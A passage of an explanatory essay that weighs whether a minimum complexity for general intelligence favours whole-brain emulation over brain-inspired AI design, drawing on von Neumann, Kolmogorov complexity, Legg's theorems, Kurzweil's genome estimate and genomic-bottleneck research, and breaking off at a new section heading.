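# Whether a minimum complexity for general intelligence favours whole-brain emulation over brain-inspired design

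## The two routes and the argument from complexity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers have proposed several ways to build one, two of which start from the human brain. Whole-brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer closely enough that the copy behaves as the original does. In brain-inspired design, researchers build a new system based on general principles from neuroscience.

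One argument for choosing between these routes starts from the premise that general intelligence needs a system of at least a certain complexity. If that minimum is more than people can design, copying a brain looks more promising, because a brain already has the necessary complexity.

Definitions of AGI differ in emphasis. *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) stresses the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by flexibly combining knowledge gained from experience. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) requires a program that can work in different fields without retraining, so that one trained on chess could apply its skill to shogi, a related Japanese game. Both definitions use human ability as the standard. A human brain therefore qualifies automatically, so the minimum complexity for general intelligence, if there is one, cannot be higher than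 the brain's.

### Copying a brain and borrowing from one

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends a brief electrical pulse when the combined input is strong enough. Most signals between neurons pass through synapses, small junctions whose strength can change with experience. A human brain has somewhat under a hundred billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice, mostly using software whose mistakes people correct. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found complete connectomes at the level of single synapses only for small animals,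 including the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest volume of human brain mapped at that resolution is about one cubic millimetre. An emulation also needs more than a connectome, because electron microscopy captures little of the molecular detail that determines how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, using terms from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target by whatever means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something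 up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that it was missing. They call a model "whole" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the brain it represents.

"Brain simulation" also has a looser everyday meaning, which is more useful here. In this sense it is any computer model of brain tissue, whether or not it reproduces what a particular brain does. Researchers have run networks approaching the human brain in scale, with much simplified biology, on big clusters of graphics processors to find out whether the hardware could cope. The wiring in these networks cannot be that of any person, because no human connectome exists. Models of the fruit fly's entire brain are much smaller but much nearer to emulation. Researchers built them using the adult fly's connectome, and the models successfully predicted how neurons respond and what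 certain circuits do in feeding and grooming.

Brain-inspired design works differently, as an example from Yamakawa shows. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that help an animal select its actions. Neuroscientists have long compared them to a method from computer science called actor-critic reinforcement learning. In such a program, one part, the actor, chooses what to do, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. When events turn out better or worse than predicted, the program computes the difference, called the temporal-difference error, and uses it to adjust later choices and predictions. In Yamakawa's diagram, one population of cells in the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, corresponds to the software component that calculates the value of each action. The dopamine-releasing cells of the substantia nigra correspond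 to the component that calculates the error, and the dopamine signal corresponds to the error passed between components.

An engineer working from this diagram copies its division of labour and pattern of communication. The components can be ordinary machine-learning modules, and nobody has to measure synapses. By contrast, someone attempting an emulation needs a vast amount of data about one brain, but perhaps very little understanding of what each region is for.

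### The argument in four premises

Laid out in full, the argument from complexity has four premises.

1. The threshold premise: general intelligence needs a system of at least some minimum complexity.
2. The design-limit premise: people cannot reach that complexity by designing a system, even with hints from neuroscience.
3. The copying premise: copying a brain reaches that complexity without anyone understanding the whole brain.
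4. The no-third-route premise: no method other than design and copying reaches that complexity first.

The conclusion is that whole-brain emulation is a better route to AGI than brain-inspired design, and the one to expect first.

It is easy to hear the threshold premise as already favouring emulation. Taken alone it favours nothing. Write *m* for the minimum complexity that general intelligence needs, *d* for the most complexity people can reach by design, and *c* for the most they can reach by copying, all measured on the same scale. The threshold premise asserts only that *m* exists. Emulation gains an advantage from it only when

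*d* < *m* ≤ *c*.

If *m* is no greater than *d*, designers can reach the minimum too, even if it is quite high, and the choice between the routes depends on cost, speed, safety and whatever else people care about. If *m* is greater than *c*, both routes fail. This could happen even though brains are generally intelligent, because *c* is the complexity of the copy people can actually make, and a scan that missed some essential chemistry could leave that copy below the minimum. The argument therefore depends on how *m*, a property of intelligence itself, compares with *d* and *c*, which describe what people can do. Evidence that a minimum exists does not establish either *d* or *c*.

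Complexity is also not enough for intelligence. A hard disk full of random digits is extremely complex by some measures but has no intelligence. A system above the minimum must have the right organisation as well. The main attraction of copying is that a sufficiently accurate copy inherits the brain's organisation along with its complexity, whereas a designer has to find a suitable organisation some other way. But this means the copying premise requires more than its wording suggests. The copy must preserve the features that matter, and somebody must have good grounds for thinking that it does.

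The other three premises give reason to rank emulation above brain-inspired design. The argument needs the no-third-route premise to conclude that emulation will produce the first AGI, or that it deserves the money and effort. Designers can write a short learning procedure and let training on data fill in nearly all the detail of the finished system. They can also run a process of artificial evolution and keep whatever works. Neither method requires anyone to design the final system part by part or to copy a brain. If either method reaches the minimum complexity first, emulation can at best come second, even if it beats brain-inspired design.

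The possibility of learning also makes the threshold premise ambiguous, because the minimum could apply to the machine before or after it has learned. The psychologist Christopher Chabris, writing in the online magazine Edge, asked how complex the initial design must be for the simplest machine that could learn from experience to match a typical human being. Other people mean the finished system, including everything it has learned. The two readings could give very different values of *m*, since a newborn knows far less than a forty-year-old engineer. The design-limit premise is far easier to defend for the finished system, because no one proposes to write out an adult's knowledge by hand. An argument that takes its threshold from the finished system and its design limit from the starting point would compare two different things.

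### Von Neumann's two claims about complexity

The idea that complexity might have a critical level goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann's 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, published in 1951. He used "automata" to mean both computing machines and living organisms, treated as systems built from simple parts with known behaviour. The lecture contains two separate claims about complexity, one about describing complicated things and one about building them.

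The claim about description starts from a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which shows that a finite network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. This seemed to refute the idea that the brain does things no mechanism could do. Von Neumann thought it moved the difficulty to the description. A triangle is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outlines, and triangles that are only a patch of shading. Each case is easy to add, but the description grows with every addition, and triangles are a tiny part of what people can recognise by sight as similar.

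He suspected that the simplest full account of visual analogy might be "the connection pattern of the visual brain itself". A real object would then be the simplest description of itself. Later theorists made this kind of idea precise with description length, the size of the shortest program that produces an object.

Von Neumann returned to the example in his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, which Arthur Burks edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He estimated that about a fifth of the brain, or some two billion switching elements, does nothing but make decisions about visual analogies. He then stated a general rule that describing what a simple automaton does is easier than building it, but a very complicated automaton is simpler than any full account of its behaviour. He cited a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel in support.

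Burks could not work out which theorem von Neumann meant, so he wrote to Gödel to ask. Gödel could only guess, because he and von Neumann had never discussed the matter. He thought the most likely one was his own result that no one can define truth for the sentences of a language within that language. This result does show that describing what a mechanism does may take more abstract terms than describing how it is built. But Gödel added that it implies nothing about the number of symbols needed, and that describing the behaviour might well take fewer. He found a better basis in Alan Turing's universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other when given suitable instructions. No procedure can predict everything such a machine will do, so a complete description of its behaviour could only be an endless list of cases. Von Neumann's rule follows naturally if the universal machine is the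 extreme case of something that also happens in finite mechanisms, but that is an assumption, and Gödel himself called the rule a conjecture.

Von Neumann's claim about description is more relevant to the choice between the two routes than his other claim. If it holds for the brain as a whole, writing down everything a brain does and building from that specification would take longer than copying the wiring. Von Neumann came close to saying this in the discussion after his lecture. He guessed that ten or twenty years might be enough to describe the outwardly visible functions of the nervous system, and that one could then draw a network to perform them all. He expected that network to be much larger than the brain, and possibly too large to fit in the physical universe.

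This claim does not establish the design-limit premise, though. Von Neumann was talking about a complete specification of human vision, including odd cases. An engineer who wants a machine that sees well does not need to match every human judgement about what resembles what. If the claim is true, it is hard to design a replica of human behaviour from a written account. But AGI only requires designing something generally intelligent in its own way, which may not be as hard.

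Elsewhere in the lecture, von Neumann came closer to the design-limit premise. The computing machines of the day had a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of elements, while he estimated that the human nervous system had ten billion neurons. He thought it unlikely that people could construct much more complex automata without a "very advanced and subtle theory of automata and information", and inconceivable that they could construct anything as complex as the nervous system without one. Later computers are evidence against part of this view. A single modern processor can hold more transistors than his estimate of the brain's neurons, largely because engineers repeat a modest number of circuit designs many times. The number of parts is therefore poor evidence about what people can design. Von Neumann wanted the missing theory to be developed, and did not recommend copying the brain as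 a way round the problem.

His other claim concerns machines that build machines. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long stretches of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. Yet one would expect an automaton that builds another to be the more complicated of the two, because it must somehow contain a full description of its product and the equipment to carry the description out.

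Von Neumann resolved the conflict by designing a machine with three components. Component A builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and B copies the instructions. A controller, C, runs A and B, then places the copy inside the newly built machine. If the instructions describe A, B and C together, the combined machine builds another exactly like itself, with its own copy of the instructions. The instructions can also describe an additional device, F. A random change to the section describing F passes to the next generation without stopping reproduction, much as a harmless mutation does.

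People often remember the lecture for the threshold he drew from this. Automata below a certain level of complication can build only simpler automata, while those above it can reproduce themselves or build more complicated ones.

This threshold concerns reproduction and, on one reading, evolution, not how complex a system must be to think. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out that von Neumann regarded self-replication alone as trivial, since crystals do it, and that he was looking for the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection. A bacterium is above that level but has no neurons, and a computer that could do every intellectual task a person can do would not need to reproduce. At most, the result is one clear precedent for a difference in complexity becoming a difference in kind. It gives no reason to expect a similar threshold for intelligence, and does not indicate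 where one would be.

The 1949 lectures describe a minimum that is closer to computing. A very simple machine can never perform certain operations, whatever its instructions. But von Neumann observed that at some finite level of complexity, a machine can do anything that any automaton can do, given the right instructions. Above that level, a simpler machine can make up for its simplicity with longer instructions. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers reached this level long ago. Any minimum for general intelligence that computers have not yet met must therefore lie in the programs and data, or in the memory and speed needed to run them. A measure of complexity that counted only the machinery would miss most of it.

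### Who has made the argument

The four-premise form of the argument is a reconstruction. Various authors have defended parts of it, but no known text combines them all and draws the conclusion.

Clinton Kelly (2001), in *Can a Machine Think?*, came fairly close to this argument. He wrote that complex systems have properties that appear suddenly at a certain level of complexity. The artificial neural networks of the time had at most a few thousand very simple units, which he judged well below the level at which intelligence might "kick in". He therefore wanted simulations with far more neurons and much more realistic ones. He was equally doubtful about design by hand. He thought common sense alone would probably take millions of rules and reasoning millions more, and that nobody understood the reasoning well enough to write its rules.

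That is a threshold together with a limit on design. Kelly then asked how people could replicate something they do not understand. A supporter of emulation would propose scanning a brain, but Kelly proposed evolution. Programmers would write code for the functions they thought important, generate random variants, keep the most successful, let them exchange code, and repeat this many times. He also suggested materials that assemble themselves into circuits, because no one could specify all the connections in advance. The resulting network would start out blank and have to learn from experience. In terms of the four premises, Kelly accepted something like the first two and rejected the fourth. His threshold was also a supposition. He estimated how much information a human brain processes per second, but not how much of that processing is needed for intelligence, and he had no evidence that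 the small networks failed more for lack of size and realism than for lack of training.

Other writers have made parts of this argument. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that ordinary AI must find substitutes for what whole brains do, while emulation needs substitutes only for brain cells. This is a version of the copying premise that doesn't include a complexity threshold. In an exchange on Edge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed that powerful hardware would not be enough and said the human brain was the resource for learning how to program intelligence. Since he treated the brain as a source of methods, his remark fits brain-inspired design at least as well as it fits emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues list several motives for pursuing emulation, including scientific insight, a faster way to test treatments for brain disorders, and AI systems whose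 architecture resembles our own and may be easier to align with human values. They do not list the idea that people cannot design anything complex enough.

People who worry about the difficulty of design do not always favour emulation either. Rathi compares the routes directly and prefers a designed architecture that combines separate cognitive functions, arguing that it needs less computing power and does not have to wait for better brain scanners. Yamakawa starts from the problem that the design-limit premise describes, a space of possible designs too large for engineers to search unaided, and treats it as the main reason to build brain-inspired systems. Engineers can use the brain's architecture to decide which designs to try, and a shared reference diagram lets many of them work on separate parts, including people who know little neuroscience. A supporter of emulation has to show that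 designers could not reach general intelligence even with this help.

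## What minimum complexity means and how it has been estimated

A supporter of emulation who thinks general intelligence is too complex to design needs an estimate of how complex it is. Estimates for the human brain run from about twelve megabytes to thousands of terabytes. Much of this range comes from people counting different things.

### Four ways to measure complexity

One can count a system's parts, such as a brain's synapses or a chip's transistors, or the computing operations it performs each second. Design complexity is the information needed to specify the system before it learns anything. Learned content is the information it then acquires from experience or training data.

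A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, on a conservative count, 10¹⁴ synapses. If each synapse received one signal a second, the total would be 10¹⁴ signals a second. Modelling each signal could take anywhere from one to thousands of computer operations, depending on how much of the synapse's chemistry matters.

None of these figures measures the complexity of the brain's design. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador imagines a nervous system wired as a grid, with each neuron connected to its four nearest neighbours. That one rule specifies all the wiring, whether the grid has a hundred neurons or a hundred billion. The number of parts is also a poor guide to how much a brain has learned, since a toddler's cortex has more synapses than an adult's.

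A designer can also trade one kind of complexity for another. A chess program can store good replies to likely opening positions, which takes memory, or compute them during the game, which takes operations. A minimum stated in one measure therefore means little unless the others are also limited.

Kelly's threshold was mainly about the number of parts, whereas Chabris was asking about design complexity. Design complexity matters most for the design-limit premise because people have to supply the starting design themselves or find a process that produces it. Manufacturers can add parts by repeating a circuit, faster hardware supplies more operations, and learned content comes from data.

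### Description length

A useful measure of design complexity should not depend on how wordy the designer is. Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, meets this requirement because it counts only the shortest program that produces an object. Choose a universal computer *U*, such as Turing's universal machine. For an object *x*, written as a string of bits, the description length is

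*K*(*x*) = min { |*q*| : *U*(*q*) = *x* },

where |*q*| is the number of bits in the program *q*, and *U*(*q*) = *x* means that *U* prints *x* and stops when it runs *q*.

A string of a million zeros has a short description length, because a short loop prints it. The first million digits of pi look patternless, but a short program can print them too. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a description length of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it. Random noise therefore has the highest values of *K*.

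The choice of *U* changes *K* by at most a constant, because a program written for one universal computer can run on another with an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length for every object. Mathematicians usually ignore this constant, which is safe for very long strings but can mislead someone who wants a figure for one particular object.

No program can calculate *K* for every string. If one could, someone could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose *K* is over a billion bits. The second program would contain the program for *K*, a few instructions and the number one billion, so it might be some thousands of bits long. But it would also be a description of the string it prints, which is a contradiction, because that string has no description shorter than a billion bits. If the program for *K* were longer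 than a billion bits, a larger number would produce the same contradiction, because writing down a number *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits.

Upper limits on *K* are still easy to find. The size of any compressed file that expands into *x*, plus the size of the decompression program, is an upper limit. Lower limits are much harder to find, since failing to compress *x* further may only mean that nobody has noticed the pattern in it.

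With this definition, the threshold premise can be written for starting designs as

*m* = min { *K*(*s*) : *s* belongs to *G* },

where *G* is the set of designs that would become generally intelligent given a normal amount of experience and a feasible amount of computing. The limit on computing is necessary because, without it, *G* might include a short program that simulated a whole universe until intelligent life evolved.

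Put this way, the threshold premise is almost trivially true. Program lengths are whole numbers, so if *G* has any members, one of them must be the shortest. The dispute is about how large *m* is. A single example of a generally intelligent system gives an upper limit on *m*, but a lower limit requires a proof about every possible design.

### Legg's theorem about predictors

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved a lower limit of this kind for prediction. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that read a sequence of bits one at a time and guess the next. Such a program learns to predict a sequence if, after some finite number of bits, it never makes another mistake. Legg gave these predictors unlimited time, memory and data. He showed that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence with a description length of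 up to *n*, then

*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*,

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *p* or *n*. A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

The proof builds an infinite sequence that *p* always predicts wrongly. The first bit is the opposite of what *p* predicts before it has seen any data, and each later bit is the opposite of what *p* predicts from the bits so far. A program for producing this sequence needs only *p* and a few instructions for reversing its predictions, so the sequence has a complexity of at most *K*(*p*) + *c*. Since *p* can learn every sequence of complexity *n* or less but never learns this one, the sequence's complexity must be greater than *n*, and so *K*(*p*) + *c* must be too.

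Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough. It stores the number of programs of *n* bits or fewer that go on printing for ever. It then runs all the programs in that size range in parallel until that many have printed enough bits, and copies the next bit from one whose output matches the data so far.

This is a real complexity threshold, and Legg extended it to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. Getting a figure for human-level intelligence from it would require a value of *n* for which people can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. But a short program can generate pseudo-random numbers that nobody can continue by looking at them, so people fail this condition at quite small values of *n*. The theorem therefore sets almost no lower limit on the complexity of a human mind.

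The theorem also allows a simple learner to acquire complicated knowledge. For example, a short program that detects repetition can learn to predict an encyclopaedia printed over and over. By then it has stored the entire text, none of which its designer had to put into the program. Legg's limit applies only to a learner that must succeed on every sequence up to a certain complexity, including those designed to defeat it.

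Another of Legg's results makes a figure for human intelligence look even less likely. He found a single predictor of fixed size that learns every sequence whose *n*th bit some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts from one that matches the data. Any sequence that needs a complex predictor is therefore practically impossible to compute, and there is no obvious reason an intelligent machine would have to predict it.

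The fixed-size predictor is also unusable in practice. Its design complexity is very low, but after only 100 bits it might need around 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. Legg noted that versions of his main theorem also hold for measures of complexity that include time or memory. A powerful general predictor must be complex by any such measure, but its design need not be long.

Legg's final theorem is closer to the design-limit premise. It shows that any consistent formal system able to state the question has a complexity limit. Beyond that limit, nobody can prove within the system that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity, even though such predictors exist. Legg put the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system. The proof resembles the one showing that *K* cannot be calculated. If such a proof about a predictor existed, a short program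 could search for it and print the predictor, but that program would be a shorter description of the predictor than its complexity allows. Legg concluded that research on very general prediction must at some point become mainly experimental. Engineers can still build a system without a proof that it works, so the theorem limits mathematical analysis more than design.

### Kurzweil's estimate from the genome

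The best-known attempt to estimate the brain's design complexity came out of an argument about software. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published on Edge in September 2000, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier criticised the expectation that ever-faster hardware would soon produce machines as intelligent as people. He called software brittle because it breaks where other things would bend. He also described a program that had taken an hour to index the files on his old laptop, and said the same job took all night ten years later on a much faster laptop with a much larger disk. He asked whether software is unwieldy because people write it badly or because it is inherently so.

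Kurzweil replied in July 2001 with *One Half of an Argument*, which denied that software would have to become dramatically more complex, and therefore more brittle, to reproduce everything the brain does. He put the human genome at 800 million bytes and estimated that only 23 million would remain after removing repetition, which is less than Microsoft Word. He also estimated that the data on the brain's hundred trillion connections alone would be a million times larger than the genome. He explained the difference by saying that the genome specifies processes that start with a good deal of randomness and then organise themselves in response to experience.

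Kurzweil's figure changed over the years. It was twelve million bytes in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002). Kurzweil (2007) gave 50 to 100 million bytes for the whole genome and thousands of trillions of bytes for the state of an adult brain. He likened the relationship between the two to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed image generated by a very short formula. He also thought a few tens of thousands of bytes were enough to specify the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and contains more than half its neurons. By 2010 he had settled on 50 million bytes for the genome, with half of that, or about a million lines of code, for the brain. He used the argument again in 2011, in an exchange with the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

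The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which requires 2 bits, so the genome's raw capacity is 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes. Kurzweil's smaller figures are less certain because they depend on how much of the sequence is redundant. He often cited Alu, a stretch of DNA that he said occurs 300,000 times, but the copies have mutated separately, so lossless compression must also record their differences. This uncertainty matters little to his argument, since even 775 megabytes is a manageable amount of software.

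A list of the brain's connections would need about 580,000 times the raw capacity of the genome. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes a little over 36 bits, so storing one address for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or roughly 450 terabytes.

This way of listing the connections is somewhat wasteful. Most connections are short, for example, so a more efficient code could use shorter addresses for nearby neurons. But even at one bit per synapse, the list would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the capacity of the genome. It would also leave out the strength of each synapse.

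The genome therefore cannot contain a list of the brain's connections. The rest of the information in an adult brain has to come from somewhere else, and description length gives a way to keep track of it:

*K*(brain) ≤ *K*(genome) + *K*(machinery) + *K*(chance) + *K*(experience) + *c*.

Here "machinery" means whatever turns a genome into a brain, including the egg cell and the relevant physics and chemistry. "Chance" means the random events of development, and *c* is a small allowance for combining the parts.

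Some of the gap is only apparent, because a simple rule can generate a huge amount of wiring without increasing its description length. Chance can account for more of it, since even genetically identical animals raised in the same conditions develop differently. Some of this randomness may be useful. In simulations of brain wiring, *Brain wiring economics, network organisation and population-level genomics* (2025) found that genetic variants associated with higher cognitive ability produced more random and more efficient networks. Someone designing a general intelligence would not have to reproduce the outcomes of those random events, but an emulation of a particular person would have to include them, since they helped to form that person's brain.

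The remainder is learned content. An adult's connectome contains far more information than the genome could specify, although comparing the two does not show how much of the difference comes from learning and how much from chance.

### The objections of Myers and Novella

Kurzweil's calculation became controversial in August 2010, after press reports of a talk at the Singularity Summit. The biologist PZ Myers objected to its first step, the claim that the genome contains the brain's design, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He thought the genome contained molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them. A brain develops through interactions among billions of cells, each responding to its neighbours, surroundings and history.

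One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein with 184 amino acids. He calculated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes. RHEB activates one protein complex and inhibits another, and its overall effect is to regulate how cells multiply. Biologists discovered this through experiments and could not have worked it out from the sequence alone. Myers wrote that "the genome is not the program; it's the data," and he considered development itself to be the program.

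Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its genome. He had used the genome to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He argued that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He also pointed out that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times, and he thought the cortex repeated a more complicated module about a billion times.

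Myers disagreed in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), replying that the size of a seed does not limit a process that gains information as it goes. He compared the argument to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that Microsoft Word must be simple. He accepted that the cortex contains many similar elements, but each pyramidal neuron, one of its main cell types, has its own shape and connections. These differences matter, and the genome does not specify them.

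The neurologist Steven Novella joined the argument two days later with *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He agreed with Kurzweil that computer models would eventually reproduce the brain's workings, but argued that a brain never exists before it interacts with an environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop, depth perception requires using both eyes, and the motor system has to work against gravity. Novella also thought that repetition reduced the brain's complexity less than Kurzweil supposed, because each copy of a module has its own meaningful connections to other regions and to the body. He considered the primary visual cortex an unusually easy case because its neurons form a fairly regular map of the visual field.

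Myers's comparison with a processor is a valid objection to treating the size of the genome as the complexity of an adult mind. But Microsoft Word comes from outside the processor, much as a person's knowledge comes from outside the genome, so Word counts as experience in the inequality above. Kurzweil's estimate was for the starting design. He had already distinguished the two in 2007, when he said that the brain fills with meaningful information as a child learns to walk and talk.

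Novella's examples also belong mostly under experience. They show that a compact design needs the right surroundings to develop properly and that design and learning are not sharply separate, but not that the design must specify those surroundings. A machine with cameras and a body can receive light and work against gravity without its designers specifying every image or movement.

Myers has a stronger case on the machinery term. Kurzweil counted only the genome, which does nothing without a cell to read it. In terms of description length, he measured the brain's design as a program that runs on cells. Running that program on a computer would require an interpreter, which nobody has written. The interpreter's length is the constant that mathematicians normally ignore. An interpreter based only on the basic laws of physics could be short, but using it to simulate an embryo would take an impossible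 amount of computing. A practical one would need many shortcuts, which biologists would have to discover.

Later work in biology has not settled how large this term is. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) reject the idea that the genome is a blueprint, because its parts do not correspond to parts of the body. They instead compare it to the compressed code inside an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes data through a narrow middle layer and then expands it again. The cells of the embryo do the expanding, and they have to build much of the machinery for it as they go. They leave open how much of this expansion is due to the physics of cells alone.

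A designer of AGI does not need to grow an embryo, and much of the machinery of development may have nothing to do with intelligence. The genome therefore supports only the conclusion that a compact starting design, running on cells and supplied with ordinary human experience, can produce general intelligence. An equally compact design plausibly exists for computers, but Kurzweil's arithmetic does not prove it. The estimate also gives at most an upper limit for *m*. It makes the design-limit premise harder to defend, because the argument from complexity depends on a large *m* and this best-known estimate suggests that *m* may be small.

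### The genomic bottleneck

Zador called the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck and used it to help explain animal behaviour. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents would have dug. Zador concluded that much of what animals can do comes from wiring already in place at birth, which their genomes must somehow encode.

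The genome of a small enough animal has room to list every connection between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so the list would take some 60,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The human genome is only around thirty times larger than the worm's, but the human brain has hundreds of millions of times as many neurons. Zador argued that mammalian genomes have to contain rules for wiring instead, which natural selection has refined over hundreds of millions of years.

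He also suggested that a small genome could be an advantage because it cannot store every detail of past environments and has to keep the most widely useful patterns. In support, he noted that genomes can grow much larger when natural selection allows it, as in one lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours.

Zador and his colleagues then tested whether a small set of rules could specify a working network in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a large neural network to perform a task and a much smaller one to represent the genome. Each neuron in the large network was labelled with a string of bits. The small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them.

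They first trained the large network briefly on its task. Then they trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, reset the large network to the small network's approximations, and trained the large network again. They repeated this cycle 500 times for handwritten digits. Finally, they tested a large network whose connections came entirely from the small one, without further training.

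| Task | Connection strengths and other parameters in the large network | Compression | Performance before further training | Performance after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting small photographs into ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

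Random guessing scores 10 percent on each of these tasks. When the researchers shuffled the generated connection strengths for the digit task, performance fell to that level, so the small network had encoded the arrangement of the connections as well as their typical sizes. On the video game BeamRider, initial performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. On the harder task of making a simulated cheetah run, they reported performance close to the fully trained level at 4.9-fold compression and a modest decline beyond that.

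Compression had mixed effects on later learning. A network compressed on handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one starting from random connections. With photographs, compression gave the network a better start but did not make it learn faster. Compression helped more with the cheetah. Ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as sliding along upside down, while the compressed networks ran conventionally and adapted much faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

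Even 3,500-fold compression falls well short of the 580,000-fold gap between the human genome and a list of the brain's connections. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that much greater compression should be possible in larger networks, because the labels grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Their experiments don't test this at close to the scale of a brain, and they concern only single tasks. The results are good evidence that compact rules can specify useful wiring, but they don't establish much about how compact the rules for general intelligence could be.

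Real development is noisier than this method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant in which the small network encodes a range of likely strengths for each synapse, and chance determines the actual value.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to generate the connections between up to dozens of copies of the same module. The tasks required remembering a stream of binary digits, for instance to report whether the latest digit matched one several steps earlier. When the researchers trained the connections between modules directly, the number of trained parameters grew with each added module and with the square of module size. When the small network generated those connections, the number stayed nearly constant as they added modules.

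The generated wiring was also much simpler. Hamidi and colleagues measured how many basic patterns they needed to reconstruct 90 percent of the connections across modules. The generated wiring took two to six, while the directly trained wiring took more than 25. Both kinds of network solved equally difficult tasks, so much of the apparent complexity of the directly trained wiring was unnecessary for them.

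### A short design can be hard to find

The length of a design is a poor guide to how hard it is to discover. A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long, but nobody can find one by trying every possibility, because there are about 10⁷⁷ of them. There are 2²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible files of 25 million bytes, and presumably almost none of them describes anything that could think.

Designers can do better than guess if partial success shows them which changes help. A slight improvement to a learning machine's design usually makes it perform slightly better, so a search can follow the improvements. Guessing a key provides no such guidance, because a key with one wrong bit is as useless as any other wrong key. Whether general intelligence can be reached by following improvements depends on the path to a design, which *K* does not measure.

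Lanier had raised this problem before Kurzweil brought up the genome. He suggested that evolution is slow partly because it has to search a vast range of variations for the few that work. Germs quickly evolve resistance to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Kurzweil agreed that simply setting up a huge evolutionary program would not produce human-level intelligence, because it would get stuck on poor solutions. He expected people to shorten the search by studying the brain's methods. He also argued that evolution speeds up as each stage provides better tools for the next, with human technology as the latest stage.

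In Zador's account, evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals to produce our wiring rules. If so, the genome is small partly because an immense search has already taken place, and we can't infer from its size how much work a second search would take. Shuvaev and colleagues also had to do the computationally demanding part first, since their small networks learned from large networks that the researchers were training on the task.

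Hamidi and colleagues avoided that step by adjusting the small network directly, based on the performance of the wiring it produced. In these experiments, searching for the more compact description was less reliable than ordinary training. Success depended much more on the random starting point, and some of the small networks were slow to make any progress. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) adds that researchers have yet to reproduce evolution's ability to discover powerful brain architectures systematically.

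A supporter of emulation can therefore accept Kurzweil's figure and still see an advantage in copying the brain, because a good enough scan would capture the results of evolution's search without repeating it. The size of that advantage depends on how hard the search would be for human designers. Unlike evolution, they can calculate which small changes will improve a network, and they can study a brain that already works.

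## Arguments that a mind is too complex to design

Even if a compact design for a mind exists, people may be unable to find it. Several authors have argued that minds have a kind of complexity that ordinary engineering cannot handle, and most of them start from the difficulty of predicting or analysing a complex system. But the design-limit premise is about building such a system, and people regularly build things they cannot fully analyse.

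### Loosemore's argument about method

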